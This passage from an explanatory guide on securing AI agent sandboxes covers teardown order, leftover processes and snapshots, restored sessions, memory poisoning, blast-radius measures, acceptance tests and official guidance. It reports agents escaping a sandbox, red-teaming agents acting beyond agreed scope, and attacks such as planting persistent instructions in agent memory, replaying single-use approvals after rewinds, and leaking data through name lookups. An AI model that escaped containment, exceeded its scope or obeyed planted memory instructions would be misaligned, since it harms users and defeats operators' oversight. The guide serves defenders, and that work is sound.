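| Inside the sandbox | The sales table, a background process, the shell's history of commands | Yes |
| Saved copies | A snapshot, a package cache, an image built during the task | Usually not |
| Records | Log entries, a trace of each step, the finished report | Not if they are stored elsewhere |
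| Outside systems | A temporary database, a scheduled job, a port opened in a firewall, a live token | Usually not |

The same secret can be in several of these places. If the agent types a password into a command, the password may appear in the shell's history, the harness's log and any snapshot of the disk.

An agent on a developer's computer can leave things behind there too. Docker's *Isolation layers* states that deleting a local sandbox deletes its virtual machine and everything inside. But code in the sandbox can write text to the host's clipboard, and some agents share a folder of skills (reusable instructions and scripts) with the host. If the project is mounted directly, the agent's changes to it also stay on the host, including any planted files.

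Residue can do harm even if nobody planted it. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tests coding agents on repositories and machines where an earlier agent submitted its work as complete but failed the hidden tests. The second agent gets the same request but isn't told about the earlier attempt. It inspects the inherited changes but keeps most of them, and it rarely changes files that the first agent missed. A new task that starts with files from an earlier one may therefore repeat the earlier agent's mistakes.

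### Why deleting named files is not enough

A cleanup program that deletes files by name needs a complete list of names. It might delete the sales table but miss a copy that the agent saved under another name, or a temporary file that a library wrote. Harmful code can deliberately save files under names that aren't on the list.

Deleting a file may not remove all its contents. On Linux, a process that already has the file open can keep reading it after deletion. The sandbox may also keep older versions. The hosting company CodeSandbox regularly commits each sandbox's files to a Git repository, so a file deleted from the working folder could remain in earlier commits.

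Restoring the project with Git has a similar limit. *DeltaBox* (2026), a paper on saving and restoring sandboxes, explains that a Git reset undoes file edits but does not affect running processes. A background process from the task could write its files again.

Stopping an agent can also leave its child processes running. In *MemMux*, Muku (2026) ran simulated coding agents, each with child processes, and then stopped them. When the agents ran as ordinary processes with no manager, half of their processes, ten in all, kept running and held 303 MiB of memory. In the same test, the terminal program tmux and Muku's own tool, MemMux, removed every process.

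The order of shutdown explains part of this, because when an agent's main process ends, the operating system gives its child processes a new parent, and the link to the agent is lost. MemMux therefore signals the whole group while the main process is still alive. It also checks once a second for processes that have detached themselves, and it found all ten that Muku planted. But it can miss a process that starts and detaches between two checks.

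Destroying a microVM removes every process and file inside it, whatever their names, so the operator doesn't have to search for them or know what the code did. This is a strong reason to use a new sandbox for each task, but it doesn't delete snapshots or logs stored outside the microVM, or revoke live tokens.

### When the cleanup code never runs

Programmers often put cleanup in a "finally" block, which runs whether the previous steps succeed or fail. An example in Cloudflare's *Sandbox lifecycle*, a guide to an older version of its toolkit, builds a project and then destroys the sandbox in such a block. OpenAI does much the same in a Python example. The cleanup runs even if the build fails with an ordinary error, but not if the harness stops first.

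If the harness's machine loses power, its program stops, so it can't clean up. A timeout can have the same effect when the harness runs in a cloud function with a time limit. The sandbox has a time limit too. Vercel explains that the provider kills the virtual machine when it reaches its maximum lifetime, regardless of what it is doing. Cleanup code inside the machine then can't upload the results or cancel a temporary key.

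A lost connection is more confusing, because the harness has no record of whether its request succeeded. The provider may have deleted a sandbox even though the harness got no reply to its delete request. The harness should be able to repeat that request safely, with "already gone" counting as success. Losing the reply to a create request is worse, because the sandbox exists but the harness has no record of it. To be able to find such a sandbox, the harness can choose a unique label and record it before requesting the sandbox, then search for that label later.

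When cleanup fails, how long the sandbox lasts depends on the provider's settings. Cloudflare's older toolkit stops an idle container after ten minutes by default and discards its files. If a developer turns on its "keep alive" option, the container sends a signal every 30 seconds and never becomes idle. According to Cua's *Manage sandbox lifecycle*, local sandboxes run until the user deletes them, while those in the user's own cloud delete themselves at a time limit. NVIDIA's OpenShell can delete the sandbox when the agent's command exits, but a team has to remember to use that setting.

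Stopping a sandbox does not necessarily delete its files. Vercel's persistent sandboxes save a snapshot when they stop and restore it when they resume. Turning the machine off lowers the bill, but the customer's files stay in storage.

### How an old environment comes back

A developer may think she is starting a fresh sandbox and get an old one. OpenAI's toolkit for sandbox agents can save three kinds of state, each of which restores something different:

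- Run state belongs to the harness. It includes the conversation, tool state, approvals and the agent's position in the task.
- Session state lets the harness reconnect to a particular sandbox.
- A workspace snapshot contains saved files that the harness can put into a new sandbox.

According to OpenAI's documentation, the toolkit uses a live sandbox session if the application passes it one. Otherwise, if it is resuming a run, it uses the sandbox recorded in the run state. Failing that, it uses any session state the application supplied. It creates a fresh sandbox only if it has none of these.

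Suppose a developer mistakenly includes the payroll folder in a manifest, the list of what a new workspace should contain, on Monday. She removes it from the manifest on Tuesday, but on Wednesday the application resumes Monday's run and the toolkit reconnects to Monday's sandbox, which still contains the payroll folder. The corrected manifest has no effect because manifests apply only to new sandboxes. Nothing fails, so she may not notice. For work that needs a clean start, the harness should create the sandbox itself, log that it did so, and reject any saved session.

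A new sandbox can contain old secrets if it starts from a snapshot. Cloudflare warns that if a repository's Git settings contain an access token, a snapshot saves the token with the other files, and restoring the snapshot brings it back. The developer could destroy the original sandbox and still pass a working token to the next one.

Searching snapshots for secrets helps but will miss some. Cancelling the token at the service is more dependable because it makes any copies useless. The snapshots in OpenAI's toolkit skip mounted outside storage, but they would presumably include any file the agent has copied from that storage into the workspace.

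Some snapshots save memory as well as files. The hosting company Daytona can save a sandbox's running processes and open connections. If one of those processes is hostile, restoring the sandbox starts it again. CodeSandbox keeps memory snapshots for a week or longer, and that period restarts whenever someone uses the sandbox. Its smaller archive of files is still available after a year of inactivity.

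Conversations can return in a similar way. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that stores transcripts in the user's home folder and reopens the project's latest session unless the user names another. This makes it easy to continue earlier work, but it also brings back any data or hidden instructions that tools printed during that session. Destroying a sandbox wouldn't delete the transcript.

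### When a restored agent repeats an action

Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo its effects on other systems. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and crashes before recording the payment. The harness restores a copy from just before the payment, so the agent pays again. *ACRFence* (2026) tested this kind of failure in Claude Code running with another company's model. The agent repeated a completed operation in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

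A used approval can also become usable again. *ACRFence* describes a manager who gives an agent a single-use approval to delete something. After the deletion, an employee rewinds the agent to just after it received the approval and redirects it to do something the manager never agreed to. The service that accepts approvals should therefore keep its own list of used ones where the agent's harness can't rewind it.

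A team that restores old work should recheck that the user has access, the approval is unused and the token is valid. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) says earlier systems focused on capturing and restoring state, and examines whether the facts that security depends on are still true after a restore.

### Instructions that return through memory

An agent's memory is deliberately kept after a task ends. It can save the analyst from explaining every time that her company's sales year starts in February. But if the agent saves a harmful instruction as a preference, it may load that instruction again next week, even in a new sandbox.

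Anthropic says this danger extends to product memory, project instruction files, mounted workspaces and the state folders of scheduled agents. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found five with no memory between tasks. Others, such as Gemini CLI, can write notes into project files that later sessions load along with their standing instructions.

Ending a task can create this residue. When a session closes, OpenAI's toolkit can summarize the conversation in memory files, and it puts a summary of those files into the next run's prompt. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies such automatic summaries as one of four ways an attacker's text can enter memory. The summarizing model may treat a sentence from a web page as being as trustworthy as the user's request.

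How easily harmful text gets into an agent's memory depends on the agent and the route. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code and Codex rarely overwrote their own trusted files because of outside content, but it tested such attacks only in an early exploration. Dash and colleagues tested two other agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and got harmful text into memory in an average of 50.46% of attempts. They also found that agents that write and read memory more readily are easier to exploit.

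Gadgil and colleagues mainly studied what happens once harmful text is in the agent's files. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted harmful rules in files that the agent loads automatically or reads when its instructions mention them. The rules could affect both the current session and later ones, but how often they worked varied widely between models and goals. An attacker may not need to trick the agent into writing such a rule, because developers often copy instruction files from public repositories.

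In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how long one harmful message keeps working. They added it to a single tool result in the first session, then gave the agent ordinary tasks, each in a new conversation. With GPT-5.6 Luna and a message not tuned to the memory system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 14.5–45.7% of runs, depending on which of five memory systems it used. Tuning the message to each system raised the range to 30.1–71.0%.

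Deleting the original memory entry might not have ended these attacks, because agents sometimes wrote the harmful instruction into new entries or added it to harmless ones as they worked. This happened in 18% to 40% of the later sessions that retrieved the instruction with the untuned message, and in 37% to 63% with the tuned message. Someone who finds the planted sentence should therefore look for rewritten versions too.

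Waiting for the agent to forget the instruction isn't reliable either. In another test, Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before the attack. The instruction affected a smaller share of later tasks, at most 5.3%, but still worked at least once with four of the five systems. The fifth, Letta, never acted on it in this test, although it had been among the most affected in earlier ones.

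The operator can keep dated versions of the memory and restore one from before the suspicious task. This loses useful notes made since then, but it also removes rewritten copies without the operator having to recognize them. The operator could delete fewer entries by recording which task wrote each one and which older entries the agent had read.

Keeping the text out of memory is easier than removing it later. The sales question involves comments from strangers, so the supplier could use OpenAI's read-only memory setting, which lets the agent use old notes without the run creating new ones. Telling the agent to ignore suspicious memories is a poor substitute. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found that a defence written into the prompt greatly reduced harmful writes but gave limited protection once the text was in memory.

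### A teardown in order

The harness or another trusted program should do the teardown, because code in the sandbox could skip a step or falsely report success.

1. Stop new work. The harness marks the task as closed, cancels queued tool calls and refuses new ones, including requests from helper agents and automatic retries.
2. Export approved results. It copies out only the expected files or values, checks them as it would check a stranger's input, and confirms that the copy is complete. In Docker's clone mode, the developer has to fetch any commits she wants before deleting the sandbox.
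3. Revoke access. It cancels the task's tokens at the services that issued them, removes the broker's rules for the task, and ends the identity that the sandbox used to request new tokens.
4. End the processes. It asks them to stop, waits a few seconds, and then forces any that remain.
5. Destroy the compute and storage. This includes the sandbox, its disks, and any snapshots or images that nobody has approved for keeping. Separate volumes need their own deletion, since Daytona's, for example, survive when the sandbox goes.
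6. Remove outside resources, such as temporary databases, scheduled jobs, firewall openings and public preview addresses.
7. Verify from outside. The harness asks the provider whether the sandbox still exists, checks that the services refuse the old tokens, and searches for anything that carries the task's label.
8. Record what it removed, what failed, and what it kept, with an owner and a deletion date for each item kept.

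The export comes before revocation because it may need the task's access. Revocation comes before the processes end so that any process the harness overlooks can do much less. If the operator suspects an attack, the harness should instead cut off the network and revoke the tokens at once, even if this loses an unfinished report.

A token is easier to revoke if only one task uses it. Anthropic, for example, can revoke a Cowork virtual machine's token separately from the user's. If forty tasks share one key, revoking it when one task finishes interrupts the other thirty-nine, so an engineer will be tempted to leave it active. Some services can't revoke a token early, so a short expiry time is the only limit on how long it works. If the task could create credentials, the harness must find and revoke those too, because they may still work after the original token stops working.

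The harness can delete only the outside resources it can identify. It can require a task label on everything the agent creates, but a separate cloud project for each task is more reliable, because deleting the project normally deletes everything in it without a search. The harness needs its own credentials for this step, because the task's credentials no longer work by then. Even then, it can't recall a sent email or a software package that someone has already downloaded.

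### Finding abandoned sandboxes

Some teardowns will fail, so every sandbox, token and temporary resource should be created with an expiry time. The limit should fit the task. Vercel lets a single run on its larger plans last up to 24 hours, but a sales question that normally takes five minutes might reasonably get 30 minutes. Expiry should delete the sandbox, or at least cut off its access, rather than save it for later.

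If the harness needs more time, it can renew the sandbox's time limit while it has a record of an active task. The sandbox shouldn't be able to renew its own limit, or harmful code could keep itself running indefinitely. Cloudflare's "keep alive" signal shows that a container is running, but not that anyone still needs it.

A durable workflow is one way to survive a crash of the harness. The platform saves the workflow's progress so that it can continue after the function that started it has ended. Vercel recommends this approach for managing sandboxes. But a task can still leave something behind if the workflow never starts or has a bug.

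A separate process should therefore compare the provider's list of sandboxes with the harness's list of active tasks every few minutes, and remove any sandbox that belongs to no task. It should run on a different schedule and machine from the regular cleanup, so that one failure doesn't stop both. It also has to check snapshots, volumes, tokens and cloud resources, which a list of running sandboxes leaves out. Cloudflare's *Start a sandbox and run untrusted or generated code* links to a guide on listing a user's sandboxes and recording when and why each one stops, which could supply part of the list this process needs.

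Suppose the supplier runs 2,000 tasks a day and the normal teardown fails for 0.5% of them. That leaves ten abandoned sandboxes a day, or 300 after a month if nothing else removes them. If the separate process removes each one within an hour, an average of fewer than one will be present at any time.

The cleanup process's permission to delete resources is dangerous, because a mistake could delete live work. It should be able to delete only resources with a sandbox label, and it doesn't need permission to read their contents. If a sandbox has no matching task, the process can first cut off its network access and tokens, then delete it a little later if nobody objects.

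### Keeping what people still need

Destroying a sandbox immediately makes some failures hard to investigate. If the analyst's program crashes, an engineer may want to see the files and the running process, and both disappear with the sandbox. The supplier could keep failed sandboxes for a day with no network access and no working tokens. One named engineer should be able to open them, subject to the rules that normally apply to the retailer's data. The supplier should delete them automatically when the day is up, because people forget to return to old bugs.

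There is more reason to keep state during long tasks, since an agent may wait overnight for an approval. The harness can save the run state and a list of approved files, destroy the sandbox, and build a new one the next day with new tokens. This takes longer than resuming the old machine, but it doesn't bring back stray processes. If a calculation's progress exists only in memory, this method won't work, and the operator may have to save the whole machine, encrypt the copy and set it to expire soon.

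Even an urgent shutdown needn't destroy useful work. Before MemMux shuts down an agent to free memory, it records the state of the agent's uncommitted edits and keeps the working folder. Muku tested this on only one task, and a person still has to resume the work.

For developers who can't accept a new sandbox for every task, NVIDIA suggests destroying and rebuilding virtual machines on a schedule, such as weekly. Tokens should still expire at the end of each task, so that a stolen one doesn't keep working for a week.

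After a suspected attack, the operator needs evidence that the usual teardown would destroy. The operator should send logs out of the sandbox as the task runs, because harmful code could alter them there and a crash could delete them. Anthropic found that its customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. The company lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

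Logs may not show what a hostile process held in memory, so before destroying the sandbox, the operator can isolate it, revoke its tokens and take a snapshot of its memory and disk. The operator should store the snapshot where the agent service can't read it, so that nobody can accidentally start a new task from it. The snapshot may contain customers' data and the attacker's instructions, so investigators should open it only on an isolated machine and keep it away from agents, which might follow those instructions. The phishing prompt that Anthropic's staff shared in Slack posed the same risk.

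Evidence also needs a deletion date, unless the law or an open investigation requires the operator to keep it. For an ordinary task, the operator can normally show that the teardown happened by keeping only the task number, the times, the names of the resources removed and any errors, without another copy of the sales table.

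## How can a team measure and test the blast radius?

A team can estimate the blast radius before anything goes wrong by working out what the agent's code could reach and for how long. In an invented example, a company runs an agent that checks 200 tenants' invoices for duplicates and wrong totals, and each task takes up to 15 minutes.

In the first version, every sandbox contains the same database key, which can read all 200 tenants' invoices and works for 90 days, or 2,160 hours. One tenant-hour is access to one tenant's data for one hour. A thief who copies the key on its first day therefore gets 200 × 2,160 = 432,000 tenant-hours. In the corrected version, a task can read one tenant's invoices for 15 minutes, which is 0.25 tenant-hours.

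### What tenant-hours leave out

Tenant-hours measure which tenants are exposed and for how long, but not which data the code can reach or what it can do with that data. An hour of access to invoice dates counts the same as an hour of access to bank details. A key that can change the account number on an invoice gets the same score as a read-only key, although a thief could use the first key to redirect payments.

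The measure also doesn't account for copied data, which a thief keeps after access ends. If the code can download all of a tenant's invoices in two minutes, cutting access from 15 minutes to five hardly reduces the loss. Limiting the number of invoices per task would reduce it more.

Tenant-hours are therefore best for comparing two designs of the same service. The team should record the data and the permitted operations next to the number.

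### Restoring the mistakes one at a time

In the corrected design, each task gets a new microVM that serves one tenant. The microVM holds only a session token, and a credential broker on another machine accepts this token only for reading that tenant's invoices. The microVM has no other network access. The harness cancels the token and destroys the microVM within 15 minutes.

The table shows what harmful code in one task could reach if the company brought back each of the five mistakes. It uses three more invented figures: a reused sandbox runs 32 tasks in an eight-hour day, each for a different tenant; a host runs 20 sandboxes at once; and a session token works for 24 hours unless someone cancels it.

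| Mistake restored | What the code could reach | Tenant-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | One tenant's invoices, read-only, during the task | 0.25 |
| The sandbox holds the shared database key and can contact the database | All 200 tenants' invoices during the task, or until the key expires if a thief can use it elsewhere | 50, or up to 432,000 |
| The sandbox serves one tenant after another | Files that earlier tenants left, and later tenants' invoices if the code alters a library that their tasks use | Up to 8, plus the old files |
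| A container replaces the microVM | If the code can exploit a kernel flaw, every task on the host | 20 for each hour that nobody notices |
| A written instruction replaces the read-only limit | One tenant's invoices, which the code can now change or delete | 0.25 |
| Nobody cleans up after the task | One tenant's invoices, including new ones, until the token expires | 24 |

The network rules account for most of the difference in the second row. If the key can't leave the sandbox, the code can use it only during the task, so the exposure is 200 tenants × 0.25 hours = 50 tenant-hours. The written instruction doesn't change this number, but relying on it may be the most damaging mistake in the table if the code deletes a year of invoices.

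### When two mistakes compound

Suppose the company reuses sandboxes and also forgets to cancel session tokens. Harmful code arrives in the last of the day's 32 tasks.

With reuse alone, the code would find old files but no working access to earlier tenants' invoices, and with uncancelled tokens alone, each old token would be in a microVM that the code can't reach. With both mistakes, the code would find 31 working tokens in its own sandbox. The tokens have an average of 20 hours left, so they would give 31 × 20 = 620 tenant-hours of access to other tenants' live invoices, which a team couldn't predict from the separate figures of 8 and 24.

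A broker can normally limit the harm from a stolen token by accepting it only from the sandbox that first received it. That doesn't help here, because all 32 tasks ran in the same sandbox.

Drawing on work by Willison and Meta, Podala Narasimha suggests checking whether an agent's session can read untrusted text, access sensitive data or powerful actions, and communicate with the outside or change something. Serious harm typically requires all three, so removing any one limits what a successful injection can do. The invoice agent has to read strangers' text, and the invoices are sensitive, so outside communication is the easiest to remove.

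### Acceptance tests

A team can test its design without attacking anything. It should run the tests on a separate copy of the service with invented data, so that a failure harms nobody.

| Test | What the team does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy credentials | Puts marked, worthless keys where real ones are on the host, then searches the sandbox's files and environment variables | The search finds no dummy key |
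| Two test tenants | Puts a different made-up string in each tenant's invoices, runs their tasks alternately and together, and has each request the other's invoices | Neither string appears in the other tenant's sandbox, answers or memory, and the broker refuses both requests |
| Denied destinations | Tries to contact a server that it owns but hasn't approved, look up a name in its own domain, and reach the cloud metadata service | Every attempt fails, and the team's server and name server receive nothing |
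| Crashes during cleanup | Stops the harness at a different step of the teardown in each run | Within an hour, the provider lists nothing with the task's label, and every service refuses the task's tokens |
| Revoked access | Uses a token, cancels it, then tries it again from inside and outside the sandbox | The first request works, and all requests fail within a minute of cancellation |

The revocation test should include a connection that is already open when the harness revokes the token. Some services check a token only when a connection starts, so harmful code could keep reading through the old connection afterwards.

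The team should also check that each test can detect a failure. For example, a request to a denied destination will fail if the team's test server is switched off, so the test would pass even if the block didn't work. The team should therefore confirm that the server answers requests from elsewhere. Better still, it can put the relevant mistake back into the test copy and confirm that the test fails.

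One run is not enough to catch intermittent faults reliably. If a bug sends one request in 100 to the wrong tenant, 100 independent runs have a 63% chance of catching it, and about 300 runs have a 95% chance.

The team can leave some dummy keys in place after testing. If it puts one where no legitimate program should look and sets an alarm on its use, it will learn when code has accessed something it shouldn't. In October 2026, three US agencies recommended such traps in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

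### What a passed test shows

A passed test shows that the tested route was closed in that configuration at that time, but it is little evidence about untested routes. AWS's AgentCore sandbox would have passed a test that only tried direct connections, even though name lookups could still carry data out. Claude Cowork would have passed a test of unapproved domains, but files could leave through an approved one. Docker's broker would have passed a test of where it sent the key until someone updated the kit.

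A failed test is more informative, because it proves that a route is open. The team should rerun the tests whenever it changes the image, the kernel, the network rules or the broker, and add a test for each new incident it reads about. People who try to break the design can also find routes its builders didn't think of. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend such red-team exercises. They also recommend chaos testing, which means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how the rest responds.

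AI agents can help with this search, but they may act outside the agreed scope of the test. The US agencies advise using them only where such an action couldn't harm a critical system.

### The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy

Acceptance tests check one team's design, but a team choosing a product also needs a way to compare sandboxes. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026, divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores each separately. The final column below gives rough scores for the corrected invoice agent.

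| Layer | Question | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host? | 4 (microVM) |
| Resource limits | Can it use up the processor, memory or disk? | 4 (fixed when the microVM starts) |
| Files | What can it read, write and delete? | 4 (its own disk, with no host folders) |
| Network | What can it contact? | 3 (a kernel firewall on the host) |
| Credentials | Can it read or steal secrets? | 4 (a broker outside) |
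| Actions | Can it carry out destructive operations? | 2 (the broker permits only reads) |
| Observability | Can anyone find out what it did? | 2 (a log of every command) |

The score measures how hard it is to get around the limit:

- 0 means that there is no limit.
- 1 means that the program can ignore the limit, as it can with ordinary proxy settings.
- 2 means that separate software enforces the limit, and the program can't get around it from inside.
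- 3 means that the kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- 4 means that the thing to protect, or the route to it, doesn't exist in the sandbox. A sandbox with no network device is an example.

A second score rates the control's precision from 0 to 3. An on/off switch for the network gets 1, while rules that inspect each request get 3.

Scoring compute isolation and credentials separately makes gaps easy to spot. georgebuilds gives the hosting company E2B a score of 4 for compute isolation but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read secrets in its environment variables. georgebuilds also says that the most common set-up is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, and that it gives a false sense of security.

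No product in the taxonomy covers all seven layers well, so georgebuilds suggests combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. This may overstate the protection, because a tool that runs outside one of the products gets none of that product's protection. A new component can also introduce flaws, as Docker's broker did.

The taxonomy's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, also has rules for deciding whether a sandbox addresses a threat. It counts data theft as addressed if the files, network and credentials layers all score at least 2. Cowork's original design would probably have met this condition and still let files out. The guide also gives short-lived tokens the top score for credentials, although code in the sandbox may be able to read them.

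Two of the five mistakes hardly affect the scores. The invoice company's seven scores could stay the same even if it reused each microVM for other tenants or left session tokens working for a day. A buyer should therefore ask about tenant reuse and cleanup separately.

### Who promotes the taxonomy, and has anyone validated it?

The best-known endorsement of the taxonomy is TechRadar's opinion piece *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments. He praises the taxonomy for giving "sandboxed" a definition that people can test, but notes that it doesn't cover what happens after containment fails, such as an automatic shutdown, or how quickly a warning reaches a person.

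He tried to score the environment that OpenAI's agents escaped from in July 2026, but the public accounts left out too much for him to score most layers properly. He gave the network boundary a likely 2, and it didn't hold, so a 2 isn't a safe pass mark for a capable agent.

The project has scored 26 products, and georgebuilds labels this first version as pending community review. The Coder executive reports that almost all the scores come from documentation rather than hands-on tests. The scoring guide calls these scores preliminary and warns against treating them as a security audit. A team can use the scores to decide what to ask a vendor, but a one-point difference is a weak basis for choosing between two products.

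The project also supplies a program that measures the layers from inside a sandbox. It is safe to run because it checks for write access to files without writing anything, and records the names and lengths of secrets but not their values. It can't detect monitoring outside the sandbox, and it can misidentify some virtual machines as ordinary processes. It also can't score the credentials layer if the sandbox has no secrets, but a team can add a dummy credential for it to find.

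### What official guidance asks for

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners covers much of what the taxonomy leaves out. It recommends that operators use credentials that expire when a job ends, revoke extra permissions as soon as a subtask finishes, and use isolation to stop an agent from altering its own logs. It also recommends that organizations plan and test their incident response.

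The agencies set no scores. They explain that small changes in wording can change the results of current agent security tests, which only partly capture real conditions. Their most cautious advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. A company that took this literally wouldn't give an agent its customers' invoices.

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, but it says that companies deploying such agents may use it too. The document calls AI "super intelligence" because a September executive order told federal agencies to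 use that term.

Several of its practices match the remedies for the five mistakes. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, only the access a task needs, and a strict allowlist with a monitored gateway. Before restarting any agent after an incident, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network rules and shutdown controls work.

The practices define an incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. Prompt injection therefore falls outside the definition, although many of the same controls would limit its damage. Operators need one response plan for both, because they may not know at first why an agent exceeded its limits.

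NIST also published ten principles for agent identity that month. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them as giving each agent its own identity, minimal and temporary access that an operator can revoke, and a record of its actions that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that today's technology doesn't fully meet all of them.

An earlier NIST post, from August, compares repeated approval prompts to login systems that tire people by repeatedly asking them to confirm a sign-in. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on the post, describes one alternative, a "flight plan" that sets out the permitted actions before the agent starts. Similarly, the taxonomy gives a product no credit for asking a person to approve actions.

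None of this gives a team a detailed standard to pass. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project is adapting the agency's main catalogue of security controls to AI. It proposes to cover agents, but by 20 October 2026 it had released only an outline for predictive AI. For now, a team can take its list of controls from the official guidance and the idea of enforcement strength from the taxonomy, then run its own tests.

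### What stronger isolation costs in operation

A stronger boundary can hide the agent from the company's own security team. Customers objected that their monitoring software couldn't inspect Cowork's virtual machine, and Anthropic advises other developers to expect the same objection.

The company could install monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but code that takes control of the machine could tamper with it. Logs kept by the harness and the broker avoid that problem, but they record only the code's requests, not what it did between them. They may not reveal a theft either, because, as Anthropic points out, when a prompt injection has steered an agent into sending out data, the log shows only a successful, authorized request.

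Engineers who build a custom proxy or broker have to update its rules when a service changes, renew its certificates, fix its flaws and keep it running, because the agents stop working if it goes down. A small team should usually choose a maintained product instead of writing its own, but it still has to test that product, as Docker's flaw shows.

Operating problems can also lead engineers to weaken a boundary. Anthropic moved both Cowork's agent loop and the local tools that users had added out of the virtual machine. The tools were harder to audit inside it, broke when it changed, and sometimes needed programs on the host. Each decision was reasonable, but they left more software outside the boundary.

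Users may also remove controls that get in their way, but there seems to be no published count of how many turn off a sandbox for this reason. The nearest evidence is about approval prompts, which many Claude Code users skip. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they interrupted the agent more often too.

Isolation can also reduce friction, as Claude Code's sandbox did by cutting permission prompts. A team can keep people from switching controls off by making common tasks work without exceptions and fixing blocked requests quickly. Only administrators should be able to turn off limits that protect other people's data.

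### What to repair first

A team with little time should begin with weaknesses that code can exploit through ordinary requests, because an attacker doesn't need to find a software flaw to use them. For a service like the invoice agent, this order makes sense:

1. **Remove unsafe settings.** The team should turn off privileged containers and take away access to Docker's control socket and home folders. These are usually quick changes, and any of these settings could undo the later repairs.
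2. **Replace shared, long-lived keys.** This brings the largest reduction in tenant-hours. If a broker would take weeks to set up, the team can issue short-lived tokens for one tenant in the meantime. It should revoke the old key, since someone may already have copied it, and remove any permission that only a written instruction stops the agent from using.
3. **Block outgoing traffic by default.** The block should cover name lookups and the metadata service. It makes it much harder to send out data, or any key that the team missed.
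4. **Stop sharing sandboxes between tenants.** This often needs only a change to the harness, but tasks may start more slowly until the team has a pool of unused sandboxes.
5. **Give every sandbox and token an expiry time.** Expiry limits the damage from a failed cleanup even before the team has built a full teardown.
6. **Move to microVMs.** This usually takes the most work, and the team should keep the host patched while it waits. A microVM can't protect a key that is already inside it, so the move brings less benefit if the earlier repairs aren't finished.

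The order changes if strangers can run any code on a shared host. MicroVMs should then come straight after the unsafe settings, because strangers can prepare an attack on the kernel and choose when to use it.

It also changes on a developer's computer, where there may be only one tenant but many programs act on the files that the agent writes. NVIDIA treats three controls as mandatory for coding agents: limits on outgoing traffic, no writing outside the project folder, and no changes to configuration files. It recommends but does not require separate kernels, keeping secrets out of the agent's environment, and regular cleanup. A developer whose environment variables include the key to a live system should still remove that key first, because the agent may misuse it even when no attacker is involved.
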